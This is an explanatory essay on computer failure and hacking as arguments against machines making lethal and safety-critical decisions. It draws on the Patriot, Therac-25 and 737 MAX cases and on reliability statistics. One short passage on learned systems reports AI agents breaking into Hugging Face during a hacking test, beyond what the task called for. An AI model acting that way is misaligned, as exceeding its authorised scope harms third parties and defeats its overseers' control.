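# Computer failure and hacking as arguments against letting machines make lethal and other safety-critical decisions

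## The argument from computer failure, and the terms it uses

The argument from computer failure is one of the most common reasons people give for keeping machines away from decisions about life and death. In its everyday form, the argument is that computers crash, hackers break into them and viruses spread through them, so a person should decide whether a drone fires. People reason the same way about self-driving cars, aircraft controls and nuclear plants. All of these are safety-critical systems, meaning that their failure can kill or injure people or do other grave damage. Weapons are unusual among them because they also kill when they work, so a failure changes who dies or when.

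Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped establish Pentagon policy on uncrewed systems, gave the popular version of the argument in The Cipher Brief's interview *What Happens When Weapons go to War?*: "anybody who's ever interacted with a computer knows that they fail, and they break". In the same answer, he granted that machines with good data often outperform people, and that the technology that prevents road accidents might also spare civilians in war. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) lists more complaints: attackers routinely break into computer systems, and the software has biases and sometimes catastrophic bugs.

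Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to handle weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the states had not decided whether it would be legally binding.

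### Six premises

That computers fail does not by itself show who should decide. Bridges fail, and so do people. To get from crashing computers to a human decision-maker, the argument needs six premises:

1. Computer systems malfunction. Even careful programmers leave defects behind, and some of these come to light only in use.
2. Nobody can show enough reliability in advance. Reliability is the probability that a system does a stated task correctly, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses.
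3. Enemies can make the systems fail. They can use malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer), jamming (blocking a signal) or spoofing (replacing a signal with a false one).
4. Machine failures can be larger than human ones. One cause may make several supposedly separate systems fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure.
5. Humans decide better, or at least fail less badly.
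6. A human approver, the person whose consent the machine needs before it acts, would catch the machine's errors. Automation bias threatens this premise: people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what it did not flag.

Malfunctions, missing proof and hostile interference are reasons against letting a machine decide only if whoever would decide instead does better. People also hit the wrong targets, including their own or allied forces, a mistake known as friendly fire or, among military writers, fratricide. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, adds that people commit atrocities on purpose. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who argued for the machines in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." He thought they would do a better job than humans. Answering him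 requires a comparison of how machines and people perform, which a list of computer crashes doesn't provide.

Scharre's version of the argument is narrower than the everyday one and harder to dismiss. He assumes that the weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions, and he allows that it may fail less often than a weapon under human control. He worries about the remaining cases, because a program follows its instructions even in situations that its programmers did not foresee, a weakness known as brittleness. He therefore considers both how likely a failure is and how much damage the weapon could do before anyone stops it.

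The premise about the human approver is somewhat independent of the others. Someone could accept that machines fail often and badly and still doubt that a person with a screen and a few seconds would notice a failure. Scharre treats the human as a fail-safe who limits the damage but cannot always prevent it.

### Four conclusions

People who accept most of these premises still end up asking for quite different policies.

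The strictest conclusion is that machines should never make the decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took this position in November 2018, when he called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and urged states to prohibit them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). His language was mainly moral, and it is hard to see how failure alone could justify a permanent ban, because failure rates change from one generation of machines to the next. Scharre holds that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are inevitable over a long enough time, but he says the same of airliners and nuclear power plants, which people continue to use.

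"Not yet" fits the evidence of failure better. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) called frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, while Fortune (2026) reported that the company is "not categorically against" them. Part of the American public seems to agree. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults published by the Washington think tank ITIF, found that 49 per cent backed research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment and 21 per cent favoured deployment. Anyone who says "not yet" should explain how much reliability would be enough and how one could tell when machines had reached it.

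Others would let a machine search for targets but not fire without a human approver. Scharre leans this way, writing that "whenever possible, human-machine teaming will be preferred." That qualification matters because an enemy may jam the radio link that carries the approval. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the polling firm Morning Consult ran in March among 2,200 US adults, nearly three quarters supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life. Only 57 per cent disagreed that AI weapons should ever decide on their own, so at least 15 per cent of the sample wanted a human approver without permanently ruling out machine decisions.

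The most permissive of the four conclusions is that machines should decide only where they do better than the alternative. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes this comparison in the title of a 2015 article that Scharre cites, "Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, so Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature". Under this test, the failure record of computers matters only when compared with that of soldiers, so the test can forbid a very good machine where people are better and permit a poor one where people are worse.

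Some positions combine the argument from failure with other objections. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows naturally from worries about failure, but the ban on targeting people would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon.

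### Two arguments that do not depend on failure

People often raise two other objections alongside the argument from computer failure, and both would still apply if machines never failed. One is that killing by machine offends human dignity, because nobody should be killed by a program that cannot understand what a life is. The other is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing when the machine has no guilty mind and the person who switched it on could not foresee what it would do.

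Opinion research suggests that moral and accountability objections weigh more with the public than technical failures do. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries and found 61 per cent against such weapons and 21 per cent for them. Among opponents, who could give more than one reason, 66 per cent chose the moral objection that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent the lack of accountability, and 42 per cent technical failures. A technically flawless weapon would therefore not answer the two most common objections.

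The political scientist Charli Carpenter found much the same when 1,000 Americans explained their views in their own words. She reported in Good Authority that some opponents feared malfunctions, or terrorists hacking the weapons, but the vast majority gave moral and humanitarian reasons. Many of them also insisted that "a human must remain in the loop". People can therefore make the same demand because of what they believe about error rates or because of what they believe a killing requires, and engineering evidence can test only the first kind of belief.

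### Faults, failures and attacks

In ordinary speech, "the computer went wrong" can mean several things. A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is the moment the system does not do what it should. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds a step between the two called an error, a wrong state inside the system that may later lead to a failure.

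Suppose a programmer mistypes one entry in a drone's list of enemy radars, so that the entry matches a friendly model. The mistyped entry is the fault, and it stays dormant until the drone meets a radar of that model. The fault then becomes active and puts a false record of an enemy in the drone's memory, which is the error. If a second check rejects the record, the error may never be noticed outside the system. If the drone fires, the system has failed.

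A system can also fail while matching its specification exactly, because the specification described the task badly. Avižienis and colleagues count this as failure too, and for weapons it may be the more troubling kind. Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. He considers a drone on patrol during a crisis that attacks a genuine enemy target when its operator intended no attack, even though every part of the drone may have worked. Reliability and safety are different properties for the same reason. A drone that unfailingly strikes whatever is on its list is dangerous if the list is wrong, whereas one that fails to take off is unreliable but hurts nobody.

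Another distinction concerns intent. A malfunction is a failure that nobody intended. A compromise is the state of a system that an attacker has entered or can influence. A compromised drone may fly perfectly for months, until the attacker uses the access. Menon and Vidalis likewise define safety as protection from accidental failures that result in harm, and security as protection from malicious attack. Avižienis and colleagues instead define safety by its outcome, as the absence of catastrophic consequences, without mentioning intent. The distinction between accident and intent is more useful for this argument, because a malfunction occurs when conditions happen to trigger it, while an attacker can choose when to act.

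The two kinds of trouble nevertheless share a cause. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an outside attack can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the attack take effect. Removing faults therefore helps against both accidents and attacks. A vulnerability can be a coding error, but it can also be a design decision, such as steering by a satellite signal that anyone with a transmitter can imitate.

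### Loops, drones and autonomous weapons

Scharre sorts systems by what a person can do while the machine works. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the person steps in to halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and intervene in time. He uses a home thermostat as an example. It runs with the human out of the loop while the owner is away, but if the owner can monitor and adjust it by phone, the owner is on the loop.

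In practice, there is no sharp line between having a human "on the loop" and having one "out of the loop". *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop, even though its commander can switch it off, because it selects and engages targets by itself and does so much faster than any person can monitor and react. Scharre makes a similar point about a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, where a steering wheel may give an inattentive occupant only "the illusion of control".

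An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is the US Defense Department's wording, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the standard view. It covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it, and it doesn't require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood point out that it includes landmines and missile interceptors, which have existed for decades. Some governments have preferred a much narrower definition. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The choice of definition matters to the argument from failure because, under the broad one, anyone who concludes that machines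 should never select targets must either give up missile interceptors or explain why they are an exception.

A drone is an aircraft with no crew aboard, but the word doesn't specify who or what chooses the target. Operators of a remotely piloted drone choose the target and release the weapon from a distance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that such an aircraft may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to a person. The report also cautions that public information does not always show how much humans took part in a given attack.

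Scharre's comparison of four anti-radar weapons shows that it is hard to tell from the hardware whether a weapon is autonomous. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has already chosen. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and dive on any enemy radar it finds, but the person who launches it knows only the area, not the target. Scharre then imagines two drones with the same sensor and targeting software. One sends its data to a human controller and waits for approval of each strike, while the other strikes without approval. The two would look alike from the ground, but only the one that strikes without approval is an autonomous weapon.

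A strike by a remotely piloted drone thus already meets the everyday demand that a person decide, but it still depends on computers. Software helps to fly the aircraft, carry the video to the operator and guide the missile, and a fault in any of these functions can give the operator wrong information.

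## How computer systems malfunction

The premise that computer systems malfunction covers four kinds of problem. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

Hardware wears out. Connectors corrode, switches stick and memory chips fail. Engineers can't predict when a particular switch will fail, but they can estimate how many in a thousand will fail each year. They replace parts before the end of their expected life and install backups, since two working switches seldom fail in the same hour.

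Software does not wear out. A faulty program does the same wrong thing every time the same conditions recur, so a spare computer running the same program fails along with the original. Someone has to find and correct the fault. Testing can reveal it only if a test happens to recreate the conditions that trigger it.

Testing helps much less when the error is in the specification, because testers check the program against that same specification. Such errors seem to be the most common kind in serious accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, wrote that most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, and not from errors in the code. Designers can guard against these errors only by checking their assumptions against how people will use the system.

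A machine-learning system may also err on inputs unlike its training data. To build one that recognises trucks, for example, developers supply thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. If every truck in the pictures stood on a dry road, nobody can be sure how the system will classify one covered in snow, and if it errs, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

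Real accidents often involve more than one of these.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. An Army battery of Patriot surface-to-air missiles guarding the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

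When a Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next and processed radar signals only from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the program converted the count to seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. The computer's registers, which held numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long.

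The number 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end, and a computer has to cut it off somewhere. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the Patriot kept the first 23 binary digits after the point. That makes the stored value 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046. Each tick of the clock therefore came out short by about 0.00000009537 of a second. A hundred hours contain 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was

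3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO gives the same figure, along with these for shorter running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half or more, which happens after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and by then the gate was in the wrong place at either of the speeds that GAO's figures give for a Scud. The distances in the table imply about 2,000 metres a second, while the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO quotes elsewhere would make the shift closer to 575 metres.

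Skeel noticed a gap in this account. The error should have almost cancelled out, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the machine started. If two pulses arrive a second apart after 100 hours, and the program converts both times with the same truncated value for a tenth of a second, each time is wrong by a third of a second, but the difference between them is wrong by only a millionth of a second.

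The timing error did not cancel out because programmers had only partly corrected the calculation. They had modified the Patriot several times to cope with ballistic missiles, which it was not built to fight, and at least one change introduced a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed the new routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not put it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole error of a third of a second in the result. The incomplete correction thus made an imperfection in code some twenty years old dangerous. GAO does not mention this step, so this part of the account rests on Skeel's own inquiries.

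The Army knew about the fault before the attack. On 11 February, its Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. Switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. But officials assumed that no other users ran their batteries for so long, and they did not use the Israeli figures to calculate when the system would stop working. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

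The failure to intercept the Scud was also partly a problem of specification. The Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours, during which the error remains small. Even perfect arithmetic might not have saved the soldiers, because Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Therac-25

The Patriot failed to act, whereas the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, killed patients directly because of a software fault. Its maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal.

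The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because the beam had to pass through a target and a filter that absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received it at nearly full strength. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this, whatever the computer did. AECL left some of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

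The company's 1983 safety analysis treated the computer as if only its hardware could fail. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysts excluded any remaining programming errors and noted that software does not wear out, which is true, but software can contain errors from the start. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

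The fault came to light at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, where in March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected the letter. She was experienced and typed fast. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets but checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If an operator made a correction after the check but before the magnets were ready, the screen and the turntable's position changed, but the beam kept its X-ray settings and the screen showed it as ready.

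She switched the machine on, but it stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received far too little radiation. The machine often malfunctioned, and she pressed the key to proceed, as its operators often did. The patient, whose prescribed dose was 180 rads, had probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. In April, the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, who died within three weeks.

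AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, and the operator worked out that it depended on typing speed. No amount of slow, careful testing would have exposed it, and the clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident.

In June 1985, a Therac-25 patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that he had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. Seven weeks later, there was an accident in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL, the manufacturer, suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the system to tolerate the failure of any one switch and claimed that this had reduced the hazard by at least five orders of magnitude. The redesign addressed a hardware fault, but Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the accident. When a clinic in Yakima,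 Washington, reported a suspicious injury early in 1986, AECL answered that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then, the company knew about the Hamilton accident, and the Marietta patient had sued it.

A physicist at the University of Chicago later found the same fault in the older Therac-20. Fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using the machine, because they typed in unusual ways. Although nobody had yet discovered the fault, separate interlock circuits shut off the beam before it could reach anyone, so the fault that killed patients on the newer machine was only a nuisance on the Therac-20.

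Interlocks are encouraging for the use of computers in dangerous jobs, though they are harder to apply to targeting. An interlock can check whether a turntable is in place, but it is hard to think of an equally simple device that could check whether the person in a weapon's sights is a soldier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the software worked as Boeing had designed it to. The airliner's new engines tended to push its nose up when the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle, so Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushes the nose down automatically. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, says that MCAS acted when either of the aircraft's two angle sensors gave a high reading.

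On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air jet leaving Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right. A flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and after a few seconds the program pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines jet read 59 degrees higher than the right, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

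A faulty sensor is an ordinary hardware problem, and the usual remedy is a second sensor. The aircraft already had one, but the specification did not require MCAS to compare the two sensors' readings.

Boeing had classed the hazard of MCAS activating without cause as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. In the simulator tests behind this judgement, Boeing moved the tail surface that MCAS controls but did not simulate a false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same false reading would set off. The real crews faced all of these at once. Courthouse News, reporting on a congressional investigation, wrote that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, while Boeing's internal test data showed pilots taking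 more than ten.

The assumption had some support. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same sensor problem in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the automatic trim, flew on by hand and landed. But the assumption failed for two other trained crews, which makes it a poor foundation for a safety case.

Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, suggested that the approval of the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, called two deadly crashes of "a compliant airplane" clear evidence that the regulations were flawed.

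### Systems that learn

Boeing's engineers could read the MCAS program to see what it would do with a false reading, but developers cannot do this with a large neural network, the usual kind of learned system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) calls such systems opaque and gives the example of a security camera whose learned program flags an unarmed man as a threat because of some pattern in its training data. A guard who checks the footage before acting sees that the man has no weapon. If the same program controlled an autonomous weapon, the usual precaution would be to keep the weapon out of situations where it makes mistakes, but its users may not know which situations those are.

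Wood and Rebera's argument shows why finding one error in a learned system is less useful than it was with the Therac-25, though it includes no measurement showing that such systems err often. Developers can retrain the system on the case that went wrong, but retraining also changes the internal numbers that produce its other answers, so they have to test those again. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the last version.

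Large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots, can produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones, so the user doesn't get the warning that a crash or an error code would give. They can also give different answers to the same question, because most of them generate each word partly at random. A correct answer during testing therefore doesn't guarantee that the next user will get one.

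These models may also do things nobody asked for when developers let them act on their own as agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, although the task did not call for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

### How armed forces acquire software

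The designers of the system at Dhahran, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX all misjudged how users would behave. Soldiers left the Dhahran system on for days, an operator typed quickly, and pilots did not react at once. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that the way the American military buys software makes such mistakes likely.

The Pentagon has traditionally developed software using a waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and soldiers or sailors try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. According to Ding, this leads to confusing displays, dangers that nobody discovers because the developers do not know how people will use the system, and known dangers that remain because it is too late to remove them.

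His best evidence concerns the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued in the 1970s for a display that showed whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Aegis went to sea without one, so its operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the developers in a single meeting of a few hours.

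Ding finds a similar history behind the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, in which ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station controlled the steering and engines. Sailors had been turning off the navigation system's touch screens to avoid changing course by accident. When the Navy finally surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding also traces the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 to decisions from the 1980s.

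His contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. A US Air Force software unit had developed the flight-planning program in short cycles, involving its users throughout. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the unit's engineers made several repairs within 12 hours.

Other evidence supports at least part of this. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* described poorly defined requirements as a recurring problem for the Defense Department and found that its testing was often flawed. But Ding's cases are all American, and he picked three of them because something had gone wrong. He does not count the systems that the Pentagon bought the same way and that never killed anyone by mistake. His study therefore makes it plausible that the waterfall model contributes to accidents, but it cannot show how much. The success in Kabul was a single mission, and Ding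 points out that a mistake there would have stranded an aircraft rather than fired a missile.

He probably goes too far in claiming that a better organised Army could not have prevented the Dhahran disaster. The project office had the Israeli data two weeks beforehand, and a message telling every battery to restart its computer every few hours would have kept the clock error small without new software.

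Ding's finding supports the argument from failure by suggesting that faults in military software come from deep-rooted habits and will probably carry over to military AI. It also weakens the argument by suggesting that many of these faults are avoidable.

### Correcting faults, and the rate of failure

One great advantage of software over people is that once engineers have corrected a fault, they can put the correction into every copy. A soldier who learns from a terrible mistake takes the lesson with him when he leaves, and an instructor has to teach it again to each recruit. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards. According to KSL's *US House report*, the FAA required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again, so later crews should not have to fight the program because of one bad sensor.

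Civil aviation has been correcting itself in this way for decades. Modern airliners depend heavily on computers and are very safe. Even the House Transportation Committee, in a report that blames Boeing and the FAA throughout, found it extraordinary that a new model should crash twice, given "the significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades". Anyone who argues that computers should not control anything that can kill, because they fail, has to account for this safety record.

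Part of the explanation is that airlines fly similar routes every day, record what happens and hand the wreckage to independent investigators. In war there is less repetition, recording and independent investigation. American commanders in the Gulf declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, and the Army had to learn about the clock problem from Israel.

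Correction can also come late. Nobody found the Therac-25 fault in Tyler until about ten months after the first known overdose. Boeing was working on new MCAS software after the Lion Air crash, but the Ethiopian Airlines jet took off without it more than four months later. Wood and Rebera's argument implies that when engineers correct a known failure in a learned system, they may not be sure what else they have changed.

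The premise that computer systems malfunction still holds. If each use of a machine carries some fixed chance of failure, however small, a failure becomes practically certain over enough uses. If that chance is one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in three million independent uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95 per cent. Over a thousand uses, the same machine would have about one chance in a thousand of failing.

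The premise thus establishes that failures will happen, but not that they will be frequent. Someone who wants to keep machines from deciding whom to kill needs to estimate the failure rate for the particular machine in the conditions where it will operate. The rate can depend heavily on those conditions. For example, a Patriot restarted every few hours could keep a Scud within its range gate, but one left running for more than 20 hours could not.

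## How much reliability can be shown in advance

The obvious way to estimate a machine's failure rate is to run it repeatedly and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes very many runs, and a short calculation gives the minimum number.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p each time it does a task, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A clean record doesn't show that p is zero, because a machine that fails once in a million uses would also pass most tests. Testers can only ask how high p could be before a clean record became implausible. They usually draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent:

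(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians then call 1 in 10,000 the 95 per cent upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. If one trial fails, testers need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

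By the same rule, it takes only 300 trials without a failure to show that a machine fails less than once in 100 uses. The difficulty of showing that a machine is reliable enough therefore depends on how much reliability the job requires.

### One failure in a billion hours

According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most frequently quoted reliability requirement is that for civil airliners, which should have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even if a critical system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure over 30 years.

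By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of one per billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

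The two NASA researchers then looked for shortcuts, such as correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The early faults are easy to find because they cause frequent failures. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

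Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, the system could be much more reliable than any one of them, but testers would have to show that they do. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently, which would make joint failures a thousand times rarer than they are.

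Using degrees of belief, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program, t hours without failure give an even chance of another t hours without failure. The observer can claim much higher reliability only by starting out confident in the program, and a developer's good record does not justify enough confidence for that. For example, if a method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, the same style of reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success.

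Both papers concluded that no available method could demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable products exist, and cite American telephone exchanges that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But they argue that even if engineers achieved the required reliability, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

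Regulators who certified airliner software declined to set a numerical target for software errors and relied on good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection as well. Measuring reliability is realistic at such moderate levels. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written from Britain's defence research laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

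These results are therefore a strong objection to promises of a near-perfect weapon, but a much weaker one if the weapon only has to do better than people who make mistakes fairly often. If soldiers misidentified one target in 100, for example, a few hundred trials without an error could in principle show that a machine did better.

### Driverless cars as a worked case

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the same 3/n rule, a company would have to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher.

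Since real cars will have some fatal crashes, the two RAND researchers also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20 per cent. The estimate would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving. Finally, they assumed the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers and asked how many miles would give an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

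| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to show a rate no worse than people's | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20 per cent better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Showing an improvement of only 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles. Safer cars are harder to assess this way because they have fewer failures to count.

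A decade later, Waymo has almost reached the smallest of the mileage figures for deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reported that the company's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. But that record includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit him. His death counts because the human benchmark includes every death, whoever caused it, and it raises the minimum to about 435 million miles. Waymo's mileage can support conclusions about injuries, but Clubic notes that it is still too small to isolate fatal crashes.

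### What war does to the calculation

Waymo also gathers its evidence on streets much like those where its cars will drive next year. An army does not have this advantage, and war makes the calculation less reliable in several ways.

The trials have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability varies between environments, and that engineers cannot calculate it for one environment from measurements made in another. Testing a program on thirty thousand pictures of tanks on a firing range gives little evidence of how well it will recognize tanks under snow in a town. If the pictures all come from one afternoon, they aren't independent trials either. Testers must also know the right answer in each trial. On a range they know which dummies represent soldiers, but after a real strike an army may never learn who was killed.

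The system also has to stay the same during the trials. Programmers can introduce a new fault while correcting an old one, and only more trials can show that they haven't. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after every change. The developers Wood and Rebera describe may retrain a model every few weeks, so they could replace it before anyone had finished the 30,000 trials.

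The 3/n rule also assumes that failures happen by chance, but an enemy looks for the conditions that cause them. If one paint pattern in a billion made a classifier mistake a tank for a bus, random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every tank.

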